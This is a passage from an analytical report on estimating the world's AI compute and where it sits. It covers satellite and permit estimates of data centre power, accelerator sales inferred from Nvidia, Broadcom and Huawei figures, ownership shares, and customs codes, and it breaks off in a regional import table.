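Epoch AI's database covers 96 AI data centres, most of them in the United States. Its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and sometimes by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus, they came across unlisted sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. If a news story gives only a county, they search satellite images for cleared land and buildings like the company's others. They found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

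From above, an AI data centre can look like a warehouse or factory, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Identifying individual fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

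The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

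The overhead exists because lighting and power supplies also give off heat. The researchers counted seven cooling towers at one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW by standard industry rules.

Air-quality permits provide separate evidence of a site's power capacity. US data centres normally need one for their backup power because diesel generators pollute the air. The application lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often buy enough backup to cover a site's peak load, but some buy much less, especially at the largest AI sites, so an estimate based on generators alone can be too low. Applications may also include the building plans and the owner's name.

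Company statements are most useful when researchers can check them. SpaceX reported in a filing that the next phase of Colossus 2 would add at least 220,000 GB300 accelerators and more than 400 MW. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* puts the site at about 830 MW of server power in June 2026, including that phase. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW, so the filing was plausible. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the US think tank FAS argues for using satellite images as an independent check on permits and company publications. Its study drew on Epoch AI's project, so it does not test the method independently.

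Images don't show which accelerators are inside. Where no company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from the owner's known purchases and the opening date. It assumes that a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025 has B200s, and that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of TPU v6e and v7. This inference is probably the weakest step for a company that buys several types and doesn't say where it installs them.

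### How large the errors are

In the two cases where the researchers obtained a true cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exact. In other cases, they compared their estimates with other evidence, such as the power implied by a known number of accelerators, and the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. This comparison may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the method using the same reference data. They separately estimate that four in five of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a site estimated at 100 MW, this means a range of 71 to 140 MW.

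Errors of this kind partly cancel out across a region. If a state had 16 equally large sites and the errors were independent, the typical percentage error in the total would be a quarter of that for a single site. But the error from a mistaken assumption that affects every site, such as the wrong power per accelerator, would not cancel out.

Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power at Abilene, some based on reported power figures and others on the cooling equipment or the accelerators. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. It was less accurate about when the buildings would start running. The website edition of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* put Abilene's current capacity at 0.6 GW and 500,000 H100e, while the newsletter edition gave 0.3 GW and 250,000 H100e. The lower figures match the correction that followed Oracle's post. Misjudging the opening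 date of two buildings had doubled the estimate, a bigger error than any in the range of power figures.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. The researchers first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre for evaporative towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat. The researchers caught the error because the result was implausible, but a similar mistake that produced a plausible number could go unnoticed.

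The method does not work for Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium accelerators but have no obvious fans outside, so the researchers have to rely on other evidence.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Outside the United States, permits are often harder to find, so estimates rely more on satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have so few cooling towers that they are unlikely to house powerful accelerators, so Cottier and Bye excluded them, though an estimate based on floor area would have included them. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

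To check whether the buildings were running, the researchers looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured ghost images around the fans. Moving fans leave these ghost images in satellite pictures because the cameras typically record each colour at a slightly different moment. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026. A local government notice indicated that the fourth was complete in September, and Epoch AI expects it to start running in December.

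The next adjustment, for empty racks, reduced the 286 MW to roughly 217 MW, based on local reports that put rack occupancy in the area at about 76%. The three buildings in operation account for 170 MW of that. If occupancy at Huawei's campus differs from the area average, the estimate will be wrong by the same proportion.

Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which accelerators were in the racks, assuming that accelerators go into service four months after they are sold. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The top of the interval is about four times the bottom, so the compute estimate is much less certain than a typical estimate of IT power. It is at least consistent with Huawei's total sales, since the site would account for about 11% of the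 roughly 907,000 Ascend 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026.

Horinger has 18% as much IT power as Colossus 2 but only about 7% as much compute. It is still probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. After a broad search of the country's main hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

### Coverage and national shares

Even perfect estimates for individual sites would add up to a regional total only if the database included every site. Epoch AI compares the compute in its database with its estimate of all the accelerators sold worldwide, and puts the database's coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The world may therefore have 1.3 to 3.3 times as much AI compute as the sites in the database.

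The share of the world's compute covered by Epoch AI's database has risen quickly. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the database opened in November 2025 with 13 US sites and about 15% of the world's compute. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports more than 60 sites and about 27% in July 2026, and by September Epoch AI counted 86 sites and 44%. A country's total in the database could therefore have grown because researchers found more of its existing sites, even if no new accelerators arrived there.

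Epoch AI gives priority to large data centres and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the missing sites are not a random sample. It accepts smaller sites outside the United States for balance, but many data centres below 100 MW are still missing. A country that spreads its accelerators across many small sites will therefore appear to have less compute than one that concentrates the same number on a few campuses. Only three of the sites listed in July were in China, according to Liang.

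An earlier dataset by Pilz and colleagues had lower coverage, which they estimate at 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. To find these systems, they searched the web for terms such as "GPU cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows, used a language model to pick out the systems mentioned on more than 20,000 websites, and checked the candidates by hand.

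Coverage varied widely around that average. The dataset included about 43% of Meta's accelerators and none of Apple's. It included 20–37% of all H100s and H200s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the accelerators that Nvidia designed for China. Companies that sell or rent out accelerators benefit from publicising large systems, while Google mostly used its TPUs itself and had less reason to publicise them. Chinese owners may also have kept quiet to avoid attention from US regulators.

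The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%. Those shares are correct for the world only if the dataset covered both countries equally well. Correcting them for different levels of coverage gives:

| Assumed coverage | US share | China's share | US compute relative to China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 75% | 15% | 5 times |
| 20% in the US, 10% in China, 15% elsewhere | 63% | 25% | 2.5 times |
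| 10% in the US, 20% in China, 15% elsewhere | 84% | 8% | 10 times |

All these levels are within the 10–20% that Pilz and colleagues give for the whole dataset. They defend their national shares by comparing their Chinese total with one from the market research firm IDC. The comparison implies coverage of 10–20% in every year from 2020 to 2024. Coverage was 20% in 2024, so 15% may be too high for China. A customs-based estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also supports this, with 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The US share is similar in both, although the methods and periods differ.

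The choice of precision also matters. The US systems in the dataset had 4.8 times the performance of the Chinese ones in 16-bit FLOP/s, but 7.7 times in H100e, which Pilz and colleagues based on the lowest precision each accelerator supports. This is probably because fewer of the accelerators in China ran faster at 8 bits than at 16.

With such low coverage, one new entry can shift a country's share. Colossus 1 alone accounted for nearly a quarter of the US total in H100e. China's share of the dataset rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, and Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether this change was real or only appeared in their data.

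### States and provinces

Site data is the main source for regions within a country, because customs offices record what crosses the national border and accelerator makers don't publish sales by state or province. Epoch AI's database has 14 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa.

In November 2026, Xie, Bistline and colleagues published a broader inventory in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They wanted to estimate greenhouse gas emissions, so they needed to know which electricity grid each AI data centre used. They listed 9,946 data centres of all kinds. Published records rarely specify whether a data centre mainly serves AI, and they found direct evidence of AI use at only 181 sites. They trained a statistical model on those sites to recognise similar ones from features such as power capacity, power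 per rack and liquid cooling. They gave borderline sites a weight between zero and one in the totals.

By this method, the world had 13.8 GW of AI-oriented data-centre capacity in 2024, including 9.2 GW in the United States. Texas had the most of any state, with 1.9 GW, followed by Virginia with 1.8 GW and Tennessee with 1.1 GW.

These figures can be converted into accelerators only roughly. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had roughly 5 million H100e at the start of 2025, or about 360 for each megawatt in the inventory. A site full of H100s would have about 700 per megawatt of IT power. The gap suggests that much of the capacity powered older accelerators or ordinary servers, or was not yet in use. Texas would have had about 700,000 H100e at the average rate of 360 per megawatt, or about 1.3 million if all its capacity had powered H100s.

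Tennessee's figure of 1.1 GW also looks high, because Colossus 1 had only 340 MW of IT power in June 2026. Unless other sites in the state make up most of the total, the inventory may include some capacity that was not yet ready.

Projections for states are even less certain because a few planned campuses dominate them. Xie and colleagues expect Texas to have 12.1 GW in 2030, followed by Louisiana with 3.8 GW, Pennsylvania with 3.6 GW and Virginia with 3.0 GW. Louisiana had almost nothing in 2024, but Meta plans to build Hyperion there, one of the four largest planned campuses in the inventory. Another of the four is in Pennsylvania, and its operator has not been named publicly.

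The ranking of regions depends on which companies are counted. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects the data-centre electricity use of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2030. Its leading regions are Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas and Ireland, each with more than 15 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Xie and colleagues expect AI data centres in Texas to use 50.8 TWh. Their inventory includes independent developers such as Fermi America, which plans one of the largest campuses in the state.

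Some governments publish compute totals. According to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), Inner Mongolia's capacity reached 363,000 petaflops by August 2026, nearly four times its level less than two years earlier (a petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second). Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese announcements often leave out the numerical precision. Inner Mongolia's total equals about 183,000 H100e if it was measured at 8 bits, and about 367,000 if it was measured at 16 bits.

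Site data can help to choose between the 8-bit and 16-bit readings. Horinger has about 81,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match it, and one of these, at Ulanqab, is also in Inner Mongolia. If it does, the two sites together would account for almost 90% of the 8-bit total, leaving very little for the region's other data centres. The 16-bit reading is therefore more plausible, as long as the official total doesn't include much ordinary computing.

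### What official power statistics record

Official statistics could fill some of the gaps in site data, because governments can require operators to report. Rules that the European Commission adopted in 2024 require annual reports from data centres in the EU with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. That threshold is low enough to include a site with about 240 GB200-generation accelerators. Operators report their installed IT power, their total energy use and the energy used by IT equipment, so an analyst with access to the reports could calculate the PUE instead of guessing it.

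The EU rules adopted in 2024 do not require operators to report the number or type of accelerators. Operators report general measures of server and storage capacity, which do not distinguish a hall of H100s from a hall of ordinary web servers. The European Commission publishes totals for countries and the EU, and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. An analyst who applied the 100 MW calculation to a national total would still have to assume how much of the power feeds accelerators, and which types.

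US energy surveys are less specific. Form EIA-861, the US Energy Information Administration's annual survey of utilities, collects electricity sales by state and by broad class of customer, such as residential, commercial and industrial. It has no separate class for data centres, so their consumption is mixed with that of shops, offices or factories. The agency also surveys a sample of commercial buildings, but it publishes the results for groups of states rather than individual states.

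Utility sales also leave out the electricity that data centres generate themselves. Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply 20% of the electricity that US AI data centres use in 2030. They expect sites with their own generation to account for just over half of the AI capacity added in Texas by then, so the state's utility sales could grow much less than its number of accelerators.

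## How many accelerators have been sold, and to whom?

Regional accelerator totals cannot add up to more than the makers have sold. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If 72% of that compute was in the United States and about 10% in China, as Epoch AI's customs-based shares suggest, about 3.6 million H100e remained for all other countries. In that case, estimates of 2 million in Japan and 2 million in the United Arab Emirates could not both be right.

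Many regional estimates are the world total multiplied by a region's share. If the total is 20% too high, every regional figure calculated this way will also be 20% too high.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of accelerators

Nvidia accelerators provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute. The company rarely says how many it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI converts that revenue into units separately for each type of chip:

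Accelerators sold = compute revenue × share of revenue from that chip ÷ average price

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into networking and compute, and compute has made up 80–85% of it in recent years. Epoch AI deducts a few per cent for software and cloud services, then divides the remainder among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say when they announce results. For the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, they reported $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, which was about a third of compute revenue.

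Prices come from news reports and analysts. For a B200 sold as part of a GB200 system, Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000, with a midpoint of about $37,200:

$11 billion ÷ $37,200 = about 296,000 accelerators

Nvidia's quarter began in late October, so about two thirds of these sales, or 197,000 accelerators, fell in the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's published estimate for that quarter is 201,198.

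The average price is probably the weakest input. The same revenue corresponds to 333,000 accelerators at $33,000 each, or 262,000 at $42,000. Nvidia also sells some accelerators inside complete servers, so part of its compute revenue pays for other components. Analysts have estimated that a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. But most buyers get their servers from other manufacturers, so Nvidia's server sales raise its average revenue per chip by much less. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this.

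### Testing the model against Nvidia's own figures

In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that, excluding China, Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper accelerators (H100s and H200s) for $100 billion and had shipped 6 million Blackwell "GPUs". Huang counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell accelerator as a GPU, so the usual count is 3 million.

Epoch AI's estimates of Hopper revenue add up to about $126 billion. At an average price of $30,000, that is 4.2 million accelerators, close to Huang's 4 million. But Huang's figures imply an average price of $25,000, which would give 5 million. The full model, which uses a different price for each year, gives 4.3 million.

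This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI used Huang's figure to help set its price assumptions. According to Epoch AI's record of changes, its researchers found an error in January 2026 that had made the model use higher prices than they intended. Correcting it pushed the model's estimate of Hoppers above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been.

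Blackwell is a better test, because Epoch AI did not reconcile its estimate with Huang's figure. Its model gives 2.54 million accelerators (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s), about 15% fewer than Huang's 3 million. Rounding can't explain the difference, since 2.54 million accelerators, at two dies each, would contain about 5 million dies, not 6 million.

Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Its model counts 300,000 more Hoppers than Huang's figure. Those Hoppers would account for about $8 billion, enough to buy about 200,000 Blackwells, or less than half of the missing 460,000.

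Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also be too high. At the midpoints of its ranges, B200s and B300s cost about $39,000 on average. The same revenue would correspond to 3 million accelerators if the average were about $33,000. This is plausible, because HSBC analysts put the price of a B200 at $30,000–35,000 when sold in pairs with an ordinary processor. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper versions than Epoch AI assumes, and some of those are less powerful.

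If the missing accelerators were all as powerful as a GB200-generation chip, they would add about 1.15 million H100e, or 6% of the world total. That error would be small for a regional estimate that is already uncertain by a factor of two for other reasons.

### Google, Amazon and AMD

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which reports revenue from AI chips but doesn't separate Google's share. Epoch AI estimates that about $13 billion of Broadcom's $20 billion in AI revenue in 2025 came from custom accelerators rather than networking, and that Google paid about $12 billion of this. To estimate the price of each TPU, Epoch adds up the cost of the silicon, memory and assembly, then allows for Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

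Little public evidence shows which TPU models Google bought in each quarter, and this uncertainty affects estimates of total compute far more than estimates of the number of chips. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026, mainly to have Google switching to new TPU models sooner, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5% and its estimate of their compute rose by 36%.

Google's purchases are also becoming harder to separate from Broadcom's other AI sales. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports $16.7 billion in AI revenue for Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026. Broadcom began shipping a chip for OpenAI that quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

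Amazon reported in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 accelerators had "landed", which probably means they had been installed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 2.5 million, nearly 1.8 times as many. It estimated that two large Amazon sites held about a million, then assumed what share of Amazon's total that was. Amazon's figure suggests that the share was almost three quarters, if the site estimates were right. Analysts could make the same mistake in any region where they scale up from a few known campuses.

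AMD reports its accelerator revenue together with revenue from ordinary processors. But it disclosed that accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI uses this figure to work out the other quarters.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei publishes no comparable revenue or unit figures, so Epoch AI has to choose among outside estimates. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 Ascend 910Bs and 653,000 of the newer 910Cs, or about 560,000 H100e at Epoch AI's weights. The research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, or about 390,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000 Ascends, though it may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

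Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed. Epoch AI estimates 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, equivalent to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's figure falls below that interval, so the interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI calls its ranges for Huawei's unit sales "relatively unprincipled". It also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made.

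Cambricon, a smaller, publicly listed Chinese designer, publishes its unit sales. Its annual report lists 117,436 chips of all kinds sold in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 of Cambricon's main accelerator, the Siyuan 590. The chip's speed is less certain than the number sold. Epoch AI uses a reported 8-bit speed that makes each chip equal to 0.26 H100e, for a total of about 29,000 H100e. Other reports give a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion operations a second. If the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, as many accelerators are, the total rises to about 38,000 H100e.

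Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the Amazon estimates as the least certain, but that description appears to predate Amazon's disclosure, and the Huawei estimates are now probably less certain. The uncertainty about Huawei hardly affects the world total, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, but it matters much more for China. The gap between the SemiAnalysis and Bernstein estimates is less than 1% of all the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but about 16% of what Chinese companies had officially bought.

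### What a dollar buys

Prices differ so much between makers that an analyst can't apply Nvidia's prices to a company that uses other chips. The last column of this table divides the midpoint of Epoch AI's price range, or its single estimate, by the chip's weight in H100e:

| Accelerator | Price per chip | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
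| Google TPU v7 | $9,800–14,700 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | 0.67 | $6,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
| Nvidia B200 (in GB200) | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 | $15,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 (2024) | $25,000–32,000 | 1.00 | $28,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 (2025) | about $8,500 | 0.26 | $33,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (2024) | $10,000–15,000 | 0.15 | $81,000 |

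A billion dollars spent on TPU v6es bought more than six times as much peak compute as the same amount spent on H100s in 2024. The figures for Google and Amazon are what those companies pay their suppliers, so they don't include a large profit like the one Nvidia makes on each chip, or what Google and Amazon spend on designing the chips. The H20 looks extremely expensive because H100e doesn't account for its fast memory.

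### The world total

Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e covers sales from 2022 through 2025. It doesn't subtract accelerators that have failed or been retired. It also leaves out smaller makers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025.

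According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, the five largest makers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google. If sales then grew at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2024, the makers sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026. This rough extrapolation would bring the total to about 42 million H100e at the end of September.

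Newer data support this. Broadcom's TPU shipments of 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 would be 22% of the extrapolated sales for that quarter, the same as Google's share at the end of 2025.

The other is Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter ending in July 2026, which Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* puts at $89 billion. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. If 82% of the revenue came from compute, and all the compute revenue came from B300s at about $43,000 each, Nvidia sold 1.7 million accelerators, or 4.2 million H100e. The extrapolation gives 4.7 million H100e for roughly the same period. A difference of 10% is not surprising, since prices may have changed since 2025.

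### Who bought them

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements about its customers to assign the company's sales to owners. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts estimate how much each of these customers buys. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, which Epoch AI converts to about 21% of data-centre revenue.

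Epoch AI then checks these shares against each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

The largest customers pay less for each accelerator, so their share of revenue slightly understates their share of accelerators. If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 10% discount, their share of accelerators is (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1.06 times their share of revenue.

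Epoch AI uses a different method for some owners. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 accelerators and 360 MW of power capacity at the end of 2024, and it has reported its power capacity every quarter since. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025. For xAI, Epoch AI uses satellite-based estimates of the company's two Colossus sites, which together had about 550,000.

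By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the four largest US hyperscalers. This figure excludes accelerators diverted to China in breach of export rules. Epoch AI's median estimate for these is 660,000 H100e, and including them would bring China's share to between 8% and 9%.

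Accelerator ownership is becoming harder to determine. Epoch AI attributes all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google, but Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion worth for itself. Epoch AI estimates that the first gigawatt would contain about 600,000 TPU v7s, or 1.4 million H100e. CRN reports that this deployment is under way, with $35 billion in financing that Broadcom arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The legal owner could be Anthropic or a company that the investors set up, depending on the contracts.

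### Why ownership does not give location

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not estimate where the accelerators are, and notes that US hyperscalers often build data centres abroad. The hyperscalers keep their numbers for each country secret, so no one can simply divide their 71% share by country.

The amounts are large compared with most countries' totals. The five companies owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. If they kept a tenth of that outside the United States, it would be 1.4 million H100e, more than Chinese companies had officially bought.

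Comparing the share of compute that US companies own with the share located in the United States gives a rough idea of how much they keep abroad. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together owned about 78% of the world's compute, and smaller US companies owned some of the rest. The customs-based estimate puts 72% of the world's compute in the United States. The difference of at least six percentage points is consistent with US companies keeping more than a million H100e in other countries, although the two estimates cover different periods and both are uncertain.

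### What Nvidia's revenue by country means

Nvidia publishes a table of revenue by geographic area, but for years it assigned revenue according to where it sent the invoice, which could differ from where the accelerators went. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, or $23.7 billion. Nvidia explains in the same report that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue.

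Treating Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's revenue as the share of accelerators located there would greatly overstate the number in the country. About 78% of Nvidia's revenue that year came from compute, so Singapore's share would correspond to roughly 660,000 H100s at the average 2024 price. Shipments to Singapore would have amounted to fewer than about 75,000. Even that is an upper limit on how many stayed, because buyers there could have sent them on to another country.

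Nvidia's annual report for the year ending in January 2026 groups customers by the location of their headquarters instead. This removes the distortion from invoicing centres but still does not show where accelerators are. If Microsoft buys accelerators for a data centre in Sweden, the revenue counts towards the United States. A fall in Singapore's figure between the two reports could also be due entirely to the new definition.

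The direct customer is often a company that builds servers for someone else. Epoch AI reports that about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the later year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, probably including a large amount from the server manufacturer Foxconn. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. The remaining quarter or so is the most that could have been for Taiwanese end customers, and some of it may have been for buyers elsewhere in Asia.

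Nvidia also reports on what it calls sovereign AI, projects meant to give countries other than the United States their own AI capacity. These made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia named customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main buyers. Many of these projects are likely to put their accelerators in the customer's own country, since their purpose is domestic capacity. However, Epoch AI cautions that the category has no clear definition, and dividing the 15% among the five countries would require other evidence.

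## What do customs records show about where accelerators go?

Sales estimates can show who bought accelerators, but rarely where they went. Customs records can help because they cover goods that cross a border, whoever pays for them. Most accelerators cross at least one border because TSMC, which makes the chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, manufactures mostly in Taiwan, and most of the buyers are elsewhere. But no international customs category covers only AI accelerators, and one accelerator can appear in several countries' import figures before it reaches a data centre.

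### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC makes the silicon for Nvidia's H100 in Taiwan, and a packaging plant, usually also in Taiwan, joins it to memory chips. A manufacturer then mounts eight of the finished accelerators on a baseboard, a large circuit board that connects them. The baseboard goes into a server with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies.

If a Taiwanese factory assembles the server, it crosses one border on its way to a data centre in Texas and leaves two records, an export in Taiwan and an import in the United States. Manufacturers also assemble many servers in Mexico, close to their US customers, and the accelerators then cross two borders:

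| Leg of the journey | What crosses | Likely HS code | Who records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Mexico | Baseboard with eight accelerators | 8471.80 or 8473.30 | Taiwan as an export, Mexico as an import |
| Mexico to Texas | Complete server | 8471.50 | Mexico as an export, the United States as an import |
| Texas border to the data centre | Complete server | None | No customs office |

Suppose the baseboard is worth $240,000 and the complete server $330,000. Shipping the server directly from Taiwan adds $330,000 to the world's recorded imports. Assembling it in Mexico adds $570,000 for the same eight accelerators, because the baseboard and the complete server are each recorded as imports. An analyst who adds up every country's imports counts the accelerators twice, and one who looks only at Mexico's imports may conclude that the accelerators are in Mexico.

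### What the codes contain

The codes in the table come from the Harmonized System (HS), the classification that nearly all customs offices use. The first six digits of a code mean the same thing in every country that uses the system. Heading 8471 covers computers, for example, and the next two digits specify the kind. Countries can add their own digits for more detail, and the United States uses ten in total.

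One ten-digit US customs code, 8542.31.0040, is specifically for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia's accelerators belong to. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, US Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found that US imports under this code were far lower than TSMC's output of Nvidia chips would suggest. They think this is because most GPUs arrive already mounted in cards or servers, which have their own codes. This probably also helps to explain why the United States has roughly balanced trade in chips with Taiwan, even though it depends on Taiwan for its accelerators (American Enterprise Institute, *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, 2025).

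The broader code 8542.31, which covers processors and controllers of all kinds, can be even more misleading. According to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, world imports under it fell by 15% in 2023, from $356 billion to $304 billion, even though Nvidia sold about 889,000 H100s and H200s that year, by Epoch AI's estimates. Hong Kong was the largest importer, followed by China, Singapore and South Korea. The ranking mostly reflects where factories put chips into phones and computers, and Hong Kong re-exports many of its chips.

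De Soyres and colleagues instead use three codes for the equipment that contains the accelerators:

- 8471.50 covers processing units. These include complete AI servers, such as Nvidia's DGX, but also ordinary web servers and desktop computers sold without a screen.
- 8471.80 covers other computer units, including the baseboards that hold Nvidia's accelerators and various add-on units for ordinary computers.
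- 8473.30 covers computer parts and accessories. The Fed economists' example is Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics card, which mostly goes into gaming PCs. Cases and motherboards also belong here.

Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Nvidia uses 8473.30 for its accelerator cards and 8471.50 for larger systems. The same chip can therefore fall under any of the three codes, depending on what a manufacturer has attached it to.

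Ordinary equipment makes up much of the trade under the three codes. In the monthly data from the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, world imports under these codes averaged $23 billion a month in 2022, before Nvidia was selling the H100 in large numbers, and reached $50 billion in July 2025. If trade in ordinary equipment had stayed at its 2022 level, it would have made up almost half of the July 2025 total.

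The three codes account for about 2% of world goods trade, while the World Trade Organization's wider list of roughly 100 AI-related product lines accounts for about 15%. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes by whether people use the goods to build or run AI infrastructure. By that definition, AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025, and their value had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for other imports. Definitions this broad are useful for measuring how much the AI boom contributes to trade, but they include too many other goods to be used to count accelerators.

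Tariffs may also affect how importers classify their goods. The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* reports Waugh's calculation that AI-related goods faced an effective US tariff of 4.5% in 2025, against 12.1% for other goods. Exemptions covered about 69% of the AI-related imports. An importer whose product could fit two codes has a reason to choose the exempt one, so some of the growth in imports under exempt codes may come from reclassification.

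### Imports by region

De Soyres and colleagues added up imports under the three codes, using the United Nations trade database and Chinese customs data. The world total for the first half of 2025 was $272 billion, 65% more than a year earlier. Adding up the monthly figures for each region gives:

| Importer | First half of 2024 ($ billion) | First half of 2025 ($ billion) | Share of 2025 total |
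|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 106 | 39% |
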